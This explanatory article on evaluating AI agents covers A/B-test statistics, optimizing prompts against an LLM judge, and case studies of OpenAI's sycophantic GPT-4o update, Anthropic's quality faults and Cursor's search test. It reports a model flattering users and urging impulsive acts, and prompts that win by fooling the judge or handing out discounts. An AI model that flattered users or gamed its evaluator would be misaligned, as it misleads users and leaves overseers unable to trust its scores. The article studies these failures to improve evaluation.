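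Before starting, the developer should work out how many sessions she needs. Suppose she wants to detect a rise in the success rate from 72% to 77%. She accepts a 5% chance of a false positive, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of sessions for each version is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

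Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The result is about 1,190 scored sessions for each version. Because the difference is squared, detecting an improvement half as large takes roughly four times as many sessions.

This assumes an evaluator that makes no mistakes. If a judge passes 90% of good sessions and 20% of bad ones, the formula for judge errors gives measured success rates of 70.4% and 73.9%. The measured difference is then 3.5 points instead of 5, so the test needs more sessions, about 2,570 per version.

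If the service scores only 10% of sessions, AWS's default for online evaluation, each version has to handle about 25,700 sessions. A shop with 1,000 sessions a day, split equally between the two versions, would need 51 days for the test, or just over five if the service scored every session. For this reason, AWS advises developers to score 100% of sessions during an A/B test.

With AWS's 80/20 split, the test needs about 7,850 scored sessions in total instead of 5,140, so it takes eight days instead of five. The three extra days could be reasonable, since the split sends only about 1,570 customers to a new version that might be worse.

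AWS's sample output marks a result as significant with only 24 control sessions and six treatment sessions. These numbers are presumably there to show the format, but they are a poor model for a real test. In a test this small, only a very large measured difference can reach significance, so significant results usually exaggerate the improvement. A business with 100 sessions a day would need almost two months to run the test above, and may do better to run both versions on the same few hundred test tasks.

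### Stopping at the first good result

The calculation assumes that the developer looks at the p-value once, at the end. If she instead looks five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, the false positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%. With 20 looks, it is about 25%. The rate rises because the measured difference fluctuates as sessions arrive, even if the two versions are equally good, and each look is another chance for a random fluctuation to push the p-value below 0.05.

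In the example of 100 prompts, checking each test's results five times would raise the number of useless prompts that appear to win from two to nearly six. About a quarter of all the winners would then be no better than the prompts they replaced.

Sequential methods are designed for repeated looks, and the simplest kind sets a stricter threshold for each one. Under a method the statistician Stuart Pocock published in 1977, a developer who plans five looks should stop only if the p-value is below about 0.016, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. The test takes longer when the result is unclear. To keep 80% power, she must be prepared to score up to about 3,160 sessions per version instead of 2,570, though she can often stop sooner.

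Other sequential methods don't need a planned number of looks. They use a wider confidence interval that has a 95% chance of containing the true difference throughout the test. The developer can stop whenever the interval excludes zero.

AWS tells developers that they can check results at any time "without affecting statistical validity". This is true if the results they see don't influence when they stop the test. But AWS also provides sample code that checks every five minutes and stops once every evaluator (the example has only one) shows a significant difference. This procedure is sound with a suitable sequential method, but with ordinary p-values it would produce many false winners.

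AWS doesn't say which statistical method AgentCore's A/B tests use. Its guides to A/B testing mention only p-values, confidence intervals and a threshold of 0.05, and its technical reference for the results, *VariantResult*, defines the same fields without explaining how they are calculated. AWS gave more detail about CloudWatch Evidently, an earlier A/B testing service that it discontinued in October 2025. *How Evidently calculates results* explained that Evidently used sequential testing, so its results were valid at any time, and referred readers to a 2021 paper by Howard and colleagues for the mathematics. AgentCore may well use a similar method, but its customers can't confirm this.

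Datadog's default is a sequential method, which lets a developer stop a test early but needs more sessions to detect the same effect than a test with a fixed number of sessions. A developer can instead fix the number of sessions in advance, or use Bayesian analysis, which combines the results with an earlier estimate of how large an improvement is plausible but doesn't guarantee a particular false positive rate.

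AWS and Datadog also give different advice about an unclear result. If the p-value is 0.05 or higher, AWS suggests collecting more sessions or sending more traffic to the treatment. Datadog warns that extending a test with a fixed number of sessions because the result is close to significant raises the false positive rate.

Changing the split during a test can cause a separate problem. Suppose two identical versions succeed in 80% of sessions in the first week and, after a bad batch of kettles arrives, 60% in the second. There are 1,000 sessions a week. The developer gives the treatment 20% of them in the first week and 50% in the second:

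| | First week | Second week | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 640 of 800 succeed | 300 of 500 succeed | 72.3% |
| Treatment | 160 of 200 succeed | 300 of 500 succeed | 65.7% |

The treatment appears almost 7 points worse only because more of its sessions came from the bad week. AWS defines each version's mean as the average over all its sessions, so its results could be misleading in the same way. The developer should keep the split fixed or compare the versions within each week.

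Until AWS explains its method, the safest approach is to choose the number of sessions before the test starts and judge the improvement only after reaching that number. She can still end the test early if the new version is doing harm. Stopping early for that reason may mean rejecting some good prompts, but it won't lead her to release a bad one.

### Improving a prompt against its own judge

A developer can follow all of this advice and still release a worse agent. If the service generates a prompt to raise a judge's score, and the same judge scores the A/B test, the test can only confirm that the new version scores higher with that judge.

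Suppose the new prompt only makes the agent describe failed refunds more reassuringly, as in the earlier example, where the observed success rate rose from 69% to 75% without any real improvement. An A/B test with 2,570 sessions per version would give a p-value below 0.00001, and adding more sessions would only make the false result look more certain.

This mistake is more likely after automatic optimization than after an ordinary edit. The optimizer writes prompts to increase the score, which rises both when the agent does better work and when the judge makes more errors in the agent's favour. Agrawal and colleagues showed how much a search can change a score by reversing GEPA's target, so that it looked for instructions that would make a model fail. GEPA added irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, to a prompt for mathematics problems. GPT-5 Mini's success rate fell from 76%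 to 10% because the model ended most answers by copying the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

AWS's own walkthrough has a similar problem. Its new prompt tells a support agent to be proactive and offer discounts for delayed orders, and the test's only evaluator is Helpfulness. That evaluator scores responses from the customer's point of view, and customers like discounts, so the new prompt could win the test by giving discounts at the shop's expense.

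Using the same evaluator throughout lets the developer know what she is improving and track it from the first failure to the final test. This does little harm if the evaluator closely matches what she wants, as a program that checks answers to mathematics problems does. If the evaluator is a judge that has to infer whether a customer got a good result, she needs other evidence.

### Held-out sessions

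Caylent, a consulting firm and AWS partner, tried the service before its public release. Caylent's *From Prompt Edits to Performance Loops* describes how the firm compared the old and new configurations on three sets of invented customer service cases. Each case listed expected and prohibited facts and actions.

| Cases | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
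| Retail support, sample | 71.4% | 92.2% | +20.8 points (10.4 to 31.3) |
| Retail support, held out | 64.6% | 78.8% | +14.2 points (6.7 to 22.1) |
| Passenger rail support | 28.9% | 32.8% | +3.9 points (−3.3 to 11.7) |

The improvement was about a third smaller on the held-out retail cases, but the intervals for the two retail sets overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. In the rail domain, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and some cases got worse. Caylent sells help with AWS products, so it has a reason to present the service favorably, but it also reported the weak result. The study supports the claim that the recommendations can help on cases they weren't written for, but not that the gain will be the same everywhere.

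Testing a prompt on held-out sessions shows whether it works only on the examples used to develop it. This test won't catch the judge's errors, because a reassuring description of a failed refund will mislead the judge in new sessions too. Held-out sessions also become less useful with reuse, because a developer who tests 20 prompts on the same set and keeps the best is again choosing partly by luck.

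### A different evaluator

In *Optimizing a Customer Support Agent on AgentCore*, Hayase tested a new prompt for an agent that handled locked accounts, duplicate charges and requests to delete personal data. AWS's service wrote the prompt to improve Goal Success Rate, which a judge scores. Hayase compared the new prompt with the old one in an A/B test of 30 simulated sessions and added a second judge to check the first. The second judge scored the overall outcome for the customer, including whether the agent used real data and followed the correct process.

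| Evaluator | Old prompt (13 sessions) | New prompt (17 sessions) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal Success Rate (the target) | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.002 |
| Hayase's outcome judge | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.059 |

The target evaluator showed a very large improvement, while the independent judge showed a smaller one that was not quite significant. A second test, of new tool descriptions, produced a sharper conflict, with Goal Success Rate falling from 0.64 to 0.19 as the outcome judge's score rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Hayase found that in the sessions about locked accounts, both versions had confirmed that the account was locked and asked the customer to verify her identity. Goal Success Rate had counted this as a success in some sessions and a failure in others.

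The second judge had faults too. The agent using the old prompt found a duplicate $49 charge but didn't arrange a refund, and the outcome judge still gave the session 0.75. Goal Success Rate gave it 0, which Hayase agreed with. The disagreements were useful mainly for showing which sessions to read.

The trial is weak evidence of how the prompts would do with real customers. Its 30 sessions were ten copies each of three messages, so even a very low p-value applies only to those three requests. The choice of statistical method also matters in a test this small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples of yes-or-no results, gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the first row of the table, five times the reported figure.

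A second judge given the same question in different words might share the first one's errors. Better checks come from outside the conversation. The shop could count how many refunds reached the customer, and how many customers wrote again about the same problem within a week. Virani, Goetz-Weiss and Silva recommend this kind of measure in *From traces to experiments*. In Datadog's example of a support agent, they consider whether a ticket stayed closed more informative than whether the agent replied.

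### Human review

Someone should read the new prompt before it goes live. A reviewer at the shop would probably object to "avoid unnecessary verification steps" and might notice that the discounts in AWS's example have no limit. Both AWS and Microsoft allow for this review. But a reviewer can't reliably predict a prompt's effects by reading it. GEPA's remark about honey looks odd but harmless, and a reader would be unlikely to guess that such additions could ruin the model's answers.

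People therefore also need to score some sessions from both versions, without knowing which version produced them, to check whether the judge is more lenient with the new version. In the example of the reassuring prompt, the judge passes 20% of the old version's failures and 40% of the new version's. Out of 200 failed sessions from each version, it would pass about 40 of the old version's and 80 of the new version's, a difference far too large to be chance. Because only 30% of sessions fail, people would have to label about 670 sessions per version to find 200 failures. That is a lot of work for a small change of wording, but reasonable before switching to a new model.

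### Limits on cost and harm

The developer can also set conditions that the new version must meet no matter how much its score improves. Microsoft requires a new version to pass every critical safety and business check, preserve its scores on existing types of task, and stay within limits on cost and response time. Virani and colleagues advise writing these limits into the hypothesis before the test. In their example, a new prompt should raise the completeness of summaries of long conversations from 68% to at least 83%, while the tone score stays at 90% or higher and the slowest responses take at most 10% longer.

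For the refund agent, the limits might cover the cost per session, the average discount and the number of refunds without an identity check. A limit on the average discount would flag the agent that won by giving customers extra discounts. An extra $5 for one customer in ten would cost a shop with 1,000 sessions a day $500 daily.

To check that a new prompt stays within a limit, a developer should set a maximum rate and require the top of the rate's confidence interval to be below it. Finding "no significant decline" is not enough. If the new prompt doubles the share of sessions with a skipped identity check, from 0.5% to 1%, a test with 2,570 sessions per version would find the difference significant only about 55% of the time. In the other cases, a developer who looked only for significance would conclude that the prompt was safe. For a rule as important as the identity check, it is even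 better to make the refund tool reject any request without one, so that no prompt can remove the check.

Virani and colleagues suggest checking, after several A/B tests, which evaluators predicted the results that matter to the business. If Goal Success Rate rose in five tests but repeat complaints fell in only one, the developer should choose a different target for the next recommendation.

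## User feedback as evidence: OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor

Once a new version of an AI product is live, its users supply evidence that no test set contains. They rate answers, complain, keep or delete the product's work, and ask again when it falls short. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, have each published accounts of what they learned from this evidence and how it differed from their test scores.

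### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update that month made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

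The likely cause was a change in training. OpenAI has a model write responses, rates them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more responses like the highly rated ones. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, so the problem may have appeared only when the changes were combined.

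At the time, OpenAI put a new version through four kinds of check:

1. Offline evaluations scored it on fixed sets of problems in mathematics, coding, general chat and personality.
2. Experts spent time talking to it, which the company informally called a "vibe check".
3. Safety evaluations looked mainly for harm that a malicious user could do with it. A bad result here could block the release.
4. An A/B test gave it to a small number of users and compared their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

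The offline results were generally good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy either, although the company's guidelines for its models discouraged it. Managers had to choose between good results and a few people's impressions, and they released the update.

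*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) broadly confirms this account. The *New York Times* investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. According to the article, the experts' check came after the A/B test, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. The article also reports that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one too.

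OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users immediately began posting examples of absurd praise. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

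A written complaint can describe a pattern, such as praise for every idea, that a thumbs-up on one response can't capture. But the people who posted were probably more attentive than average, so their complaints don't prove that most users disliked the update. The A/B test results may have been accurate for the majority.

The rollback also restored a version with a similar fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from March, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. The company kept that version to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding.

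OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, consider an early trial for volunteers, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. But the commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

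### How a correct A/B test can favour a worse version

Suppose 10% of users bring the model a bad plan, and they approve of its response 90% of the time if it agrees with them and 60% if it challenges them. The other 90% of users ask ordinary questions that the old and new versions of the model answer equally well.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on ordinary questions | 80% | 80% |
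| Share of bad plans that the model challenges | 80% | 20% |
| Approval from users with bad plans | 66% | 84% |
| Overall approval | 78.6% | 80.4% |

With 10,000 rated conversations per version, the p-value would be about 0.002. Users were split fairly and the calculation is correct, so users do approve of the new version more, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that its advice is better.

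Several experiments suggest that people do reward agreement in this way. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, even though such responses could harm their judgment. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them. These people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than participants who chose another assistant to say they chose theirs because it gave the most useful advice.

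*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' thumbs ratings of real conversations with Claude. Conversations that a classifier flagged as potentially disempowering the user, for instance by weakening the user's own judgment, received a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured accuracy and approval for the same assistants. They used system prompts to give one model four personalities, then tested each on factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. Nearly 400 people then each used one of the four versions to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the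 others.

However, the two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary model was already quite agreeable. The study therefore shows more clearly that people rate disagreement lower than that they rate extra flattery higher. The final emails were about equally good with all four assistants, so the accurate version's lower ratings in that task did not reflect worse results.

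In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A short A/B test would record that someone enjoyed a week of constant praise, but would miss that they might later stop trusting it, or act on bad advice and regret it months later.

A rating measures the user's approval, whether the system earned it with words or actions, so the problem with GPT-4o, which people mostly used for conversation, can also affect agents that do long tasks with tools. It can be worse with agents because their actions affect people outside the conversation. If the refund agent pays a stranger, the kettle's real owner can't rate that session.

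### Claude's three faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's case involved no deliberate change to how its models behaved. From early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three separate faults in the systems that run the models:

| Fault | What went wrong | When |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Began 5 August; Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September |
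| Corrupted output | A wrong setting occasionally made the model produce Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
| Wrong choice of words | A fault in a compiler, the software that prepares programs for a chip, sometimes removed the most likely next piece of text from consideration | Began in late August; Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for one model and on 12 September for another |

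The routing fault at first sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change unintentionally increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted.

A fault in a small share of requests can affect a large share of users, because an agent makes many requests. Even if the fault rate stayed at 0.8% and each request carried the same independent risk, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one going wrong. But the risks were linked, because the system tended to send follow-up requests to the same server. Some users therefore had one bad answer after another while others had none, and an average over all requests would not show how bad the service was for the first group.

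Anthropic normally tested changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released them to a small group of users first. It says these checks missed the faults partly because its evaluation results varied too much from run to run, and partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so a task could still succeed after a corrupted step.

Rare faults also have little effect on an average. If misrouting lowered the success rate on affected requests from 80% to 50%, and 0.8% of requests were affected, the overall rate would fall by only 0.24 percentage points. Detecting that reliably would take about 440,000 test tasks on each side of a comparison. In the worst hour, the rate would fall by 4.8 points, and about 1,200 tasks on each side would be enough. But those tasks would have to pass through the same routing as customers' requests, because a test that connected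 directly to a correctly configured server would never encounter the fault.

A gradual release has a similar weakness. If only a small group gets a change at first, a fault that affects one request in 125 may produce just a handful of bad answers in that group. And a routine adjustment to the load, which nobody expected to affect quality, made the routing fault much worse.

Users noticed the faults, but Anthropic found their reports hard to interpret. In early August there were too few to stand out from normal complaints. Later, the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports contradicted one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback,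 which protected customers but made the faults harder to reproduce.

On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found all the causes and acted on them.

Anthropic's main remedy was to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where the tests go through the same routing and hardware as customers' requests. It also developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a faulty one, and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. Such a check can be far more sensitive than an average score, because a single Thai word in an English answer is enough to raise suspicion. The company still asked users to keep reporting problems.

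### Claude Code in 2026

Half a year later, in April 2026, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which again traces a decline to three causes, this time in the software around the model.

One was an instruction that Anthropic added to the system prompt because Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. It told the model to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Staff tested the change for several weeks, found no decline on the evaluations they ran, and released it with the model on 16 April.

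While investigating users' complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after releasing it.

When many evaluations are run, one may well show a small drop by chance, but the same drop in two models is less likely to be luck. Anthropic concluded that the instruction had harmed coding in combination with other changes to the prompt. The original tests were too narrow, and running them for several more weeks would presumably have given the same reassuring result. Users contributed only indirectly to the discovery. Their complaints started the investigation, but they date from early March, so they can't have been about a prompt that Anthropic released in mid-April.

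Another cause was a bug that no ordinary test session would trigger. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once if a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn. The agent kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive.

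The bug got through reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test can't reveal it unless the session includes a long pause. Two unrelated experiments also masked the bug when engineers tried to reproduce it, and finding the cause took more than a week.

The remaining cause was Anthropic's decision on 4 March to lower Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from high to medium. The company made the change because some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had correctly predicted slightly worse work and much shorter waits, but they couldn't show which mattered more to users. Many users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

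Usage figures alone would have been misleading here. Most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but many people never change a default, so this didn't show that they were satisfied.

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It will give changes that might make the model less capable a longer trial and release them gradually. More of its staff will use the exact version that customers get.

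Investigating complaints doesn't always uncover a large fault. In autumn 2025, users of OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, reported that it was getting worse, although the company's main product figures looked normal. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week-long investigation that found several small problems but no single explanation. For example, some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions could make the model switch languages mid-sentence. Customers had also begun to use more complicated setups, with more tools connected. A growing share of sessions used compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has become too long and continues from the summary. In OpenAI's tests, the agent did worse the more often this happened in a session. Some of the complaints may therefore have reflected a change in how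 people used the product.

### Cursor's test of semantic search

Cursor's agent has to find the relevant files in a program before it can change them. A common tool for this is grep, which finds text matching a pattern. In 2025 the agent also had semantic search, which finds code by meaning. For example, if the agent searched for where the program handles logins, it could find a file that never uses the word "login".

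In *Improving agent with semantic search*, a November 2025 Cursor post, Heule, Jia and Jain compared agents with and without semantic search. On Cursor's own set of questions about code, each with a known answer, semantic search raised accuracy by an average of 12.5%, ranging from 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model.

Cursor then ran an A/B test on live requests. Both groups used the same model, but only one group's agent had semantic search. Cursor measured how much of the agent's code stayed in users' projects and how often users sent a dissatisfied follow-up request.

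| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on test questions | 12.5% higher with semantic search |
| Code retained, all projects | 0.3% higher with semantic search |
| Code retained, projects with at least 1,000 files | 2.6% higher with semantic search |
| Dissatisfied follow-up requests | 2.2% more without semantic search |

Heule and colleagues explain the smaller live effects by noting that the A/B test covered all requests, many of which need no search. If semantic search raised the share of code that users keep by 5 percentage points on requests that depend on it, and 6% of requests did, the average across all requests would rise by 0.3 points. If about half did, as might happen in a very large project, the average would rise by about 2.6 points.

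The two tests also measured different things. The offline questions required the agent to find information, so a better search tool could directly improve the score. Whether a user keeps code depends on many other things, such as how well the agent wrote it. An agent without semantic search may also find the right file after a few more attempts with grep, so the user gets the same code a little later. Similarly, GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that when GitHub gave its coding agent semantic search, tasks took 2% less time and quality did not change.

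The live effects are small, and the post gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals to show how precise they are. It also doesn't make clear whether the figures are relative changes or percentage points. If 10% of requests normally led to a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative increase of 2.2% would bring the figure to 10.2%, while an increase of 2.2 points would bring it to 12.2%. The effect is larger in large projects, as one would expect if the tool helps, which makes the result more believable, but the company is reporting on its own feature.

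Cursor has since retired semantic search. When a user called Alphayellowcat asked about the change in the company forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, staff replied that newer models had become so good at using grep that semantic search no longer helped meaningfully. Another participant objected that grep works less well for someone who doesn't know what a feature is called in the code. Staff answered that the agent tries several likely terms at once. They cited their own testing but gave no figures. The 2025 result may have been correct for that year's models, but it couldn't show that semantic search would stay useful.

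### What retained code measures

In a later post, *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz define Cursor's "Keep Rate" as the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. This measure has an advantage over a rating because users have a practical reason to remove code that doesn't work, and it requires no extra effort from them.

But code can stay because nobody has read it. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that 59% of the agent-written code in *SWE-chat*, the dataset of real programming sessions that Transluce used, ended up in users' saved versions. The figure was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the saved code and 56% where the person and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure could mean better code or less careful checking.

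Their security results suggest that less checking is at least part of the explanation. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in work that the agent wrote almost alone, and 0.15 in shared work. Users therefore kept more code from the kind of session that introduced about three times as many vulnerabilities per line. People may give different tasks to an agent working alone, so the comparison doesn't prove that less checking caused the difference, but it does show that a high retention rate doesn't guarantee safe code.

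Teams can also delete good code, for example when they drop a feature. The result also depends on when the code is checked. A check after one day will miss a bug found a month later, while a check after a year will include many deletions that have nothing to do with the agent.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, examined how much such choices matter. They followed 854,139 lines that people and agents had added to 215 open-source projects and compared how long each group's lines stayed unmodified. They repeated the analysis in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count lines or whole contributions and how to track a line that moved.

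Code from agents supervised by a developer, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and the analytical choices changed the size of this difference but rarely its direction. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, the result depended on these choices. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code when each line counted as independent evidence. But lines in the same project often change together, for example when a team decides to delete an old component containing 5,000 lines. After Rahman and colleagues allowed for this, only three of the 22 analyses found that people modified Devin's code sooner.

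Cursor's A/B test avoids some of these difficulties because it assigned the tool at random and counted both groups' code the same way. A team that drops a feature is equally likely to be in either group. Random assignment doesn't help if the tool itself affects how carefully people check the code. An agent that described its work more persuasively could raise the Keep Rate without writing better code, just as a more reassuring refund agent could raise a judge's score.

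Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company looks for several signals that move in the same direction instead of relying on this measure alone. Jain also says that live tests can reveal changes that satisfy an automatic grader but make the product worse for developers. Cursor dropped one promising idea after a live test of a more expensive model for summarising long conversations, because the agent's work hardly improved.

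### Ratings, complaints, retained work and repeat requests

| Evidence | Who supplies it | When it arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | The few users who press a button | Usually within seconds or minutes | They reward answers that please, and the people who rate may not be typical |
| Complaints | Users who notice a problem and take the trouble to report it | Often days or weeks before a pattern is clear | Several causes can overlap, and many failures produce no complaint |
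| Retained work | Everyone who keeps, changes or deletes what the agent made | Hours to months later, depending on the interval | Bad work stays if nobody checks it, and good work goes when plans change |
| Repeat requests and corrections | Users who continue the conversation or come back | Minutes to days later | A new problem can look like a failed answer, and people who give up send nothing |

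Ratings are scarce because, as *UXBench* (2026) notes, pressing a rating button does almost nothing to help users finish their task. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used a programming assistant at Google. The developers rated 0.6% of about 36,000 turns. A language model detected positive or negative feelings in the developers' next messages for about 8% of turns. At these rates, if the refund agent handled 3,000 turns a day, the shop would get 18 ratings and about 240 messages with a detectable feeling each day.

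Those messages are easy to misread. The model's labels matched people's in 75% of a sample, and it often labelled pasted error logs as angry messages until the researchers restricted it to the developer's own words. Heule and Katz treat a pasted error report as a reliable sign that Cursor's agent failed, but a developer may also paste an error from another part of the program and ask the agent to fix it. Nam and colleagues add that a user can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one.

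Heule and Katz also regard a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success. In ordinary chat, a lack of complaints is weaker evidence of success. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Some of these users accepted a confident wrong answer, and others left.

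The exact figure is uncertain. Most of the conversations contained only one user message, so the user had no chance to object, and in longer conversations the invisible share fell to 50%. A model also assigned the labels, and Potts and Sudhof checked it mainly against another model. When they had newer models answer 2,000 of the same requests, they found far fewer failures, but most of those were still invisible.

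Programmers seem to object much more often. In SWE-chat, users of Claude Code corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Programmers can run the code to check whether it works, so when they move on to another task, that is stronger evidence that the agent succeeded than when someone who asked for a medical fact moves on. But running the code may not reveal a security hole.

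A customer of the refund agent can check whether the money arrived, but not whether the agent followed shop policy. If a stranger collects the refund for the kettle, the error may go unnoticed for weeks, until the real buyer asks for her money.

Her complaint will be far more useful if the shop can connect it to the session that caused the problem. OpenAI improved Codex's feedback command for this reason, and Tibo reports that engineers could then trace a reported conversation through the company's systems to the hardware that processed it. The shop could use the order number to find both the stranger's session and the missing identity check.
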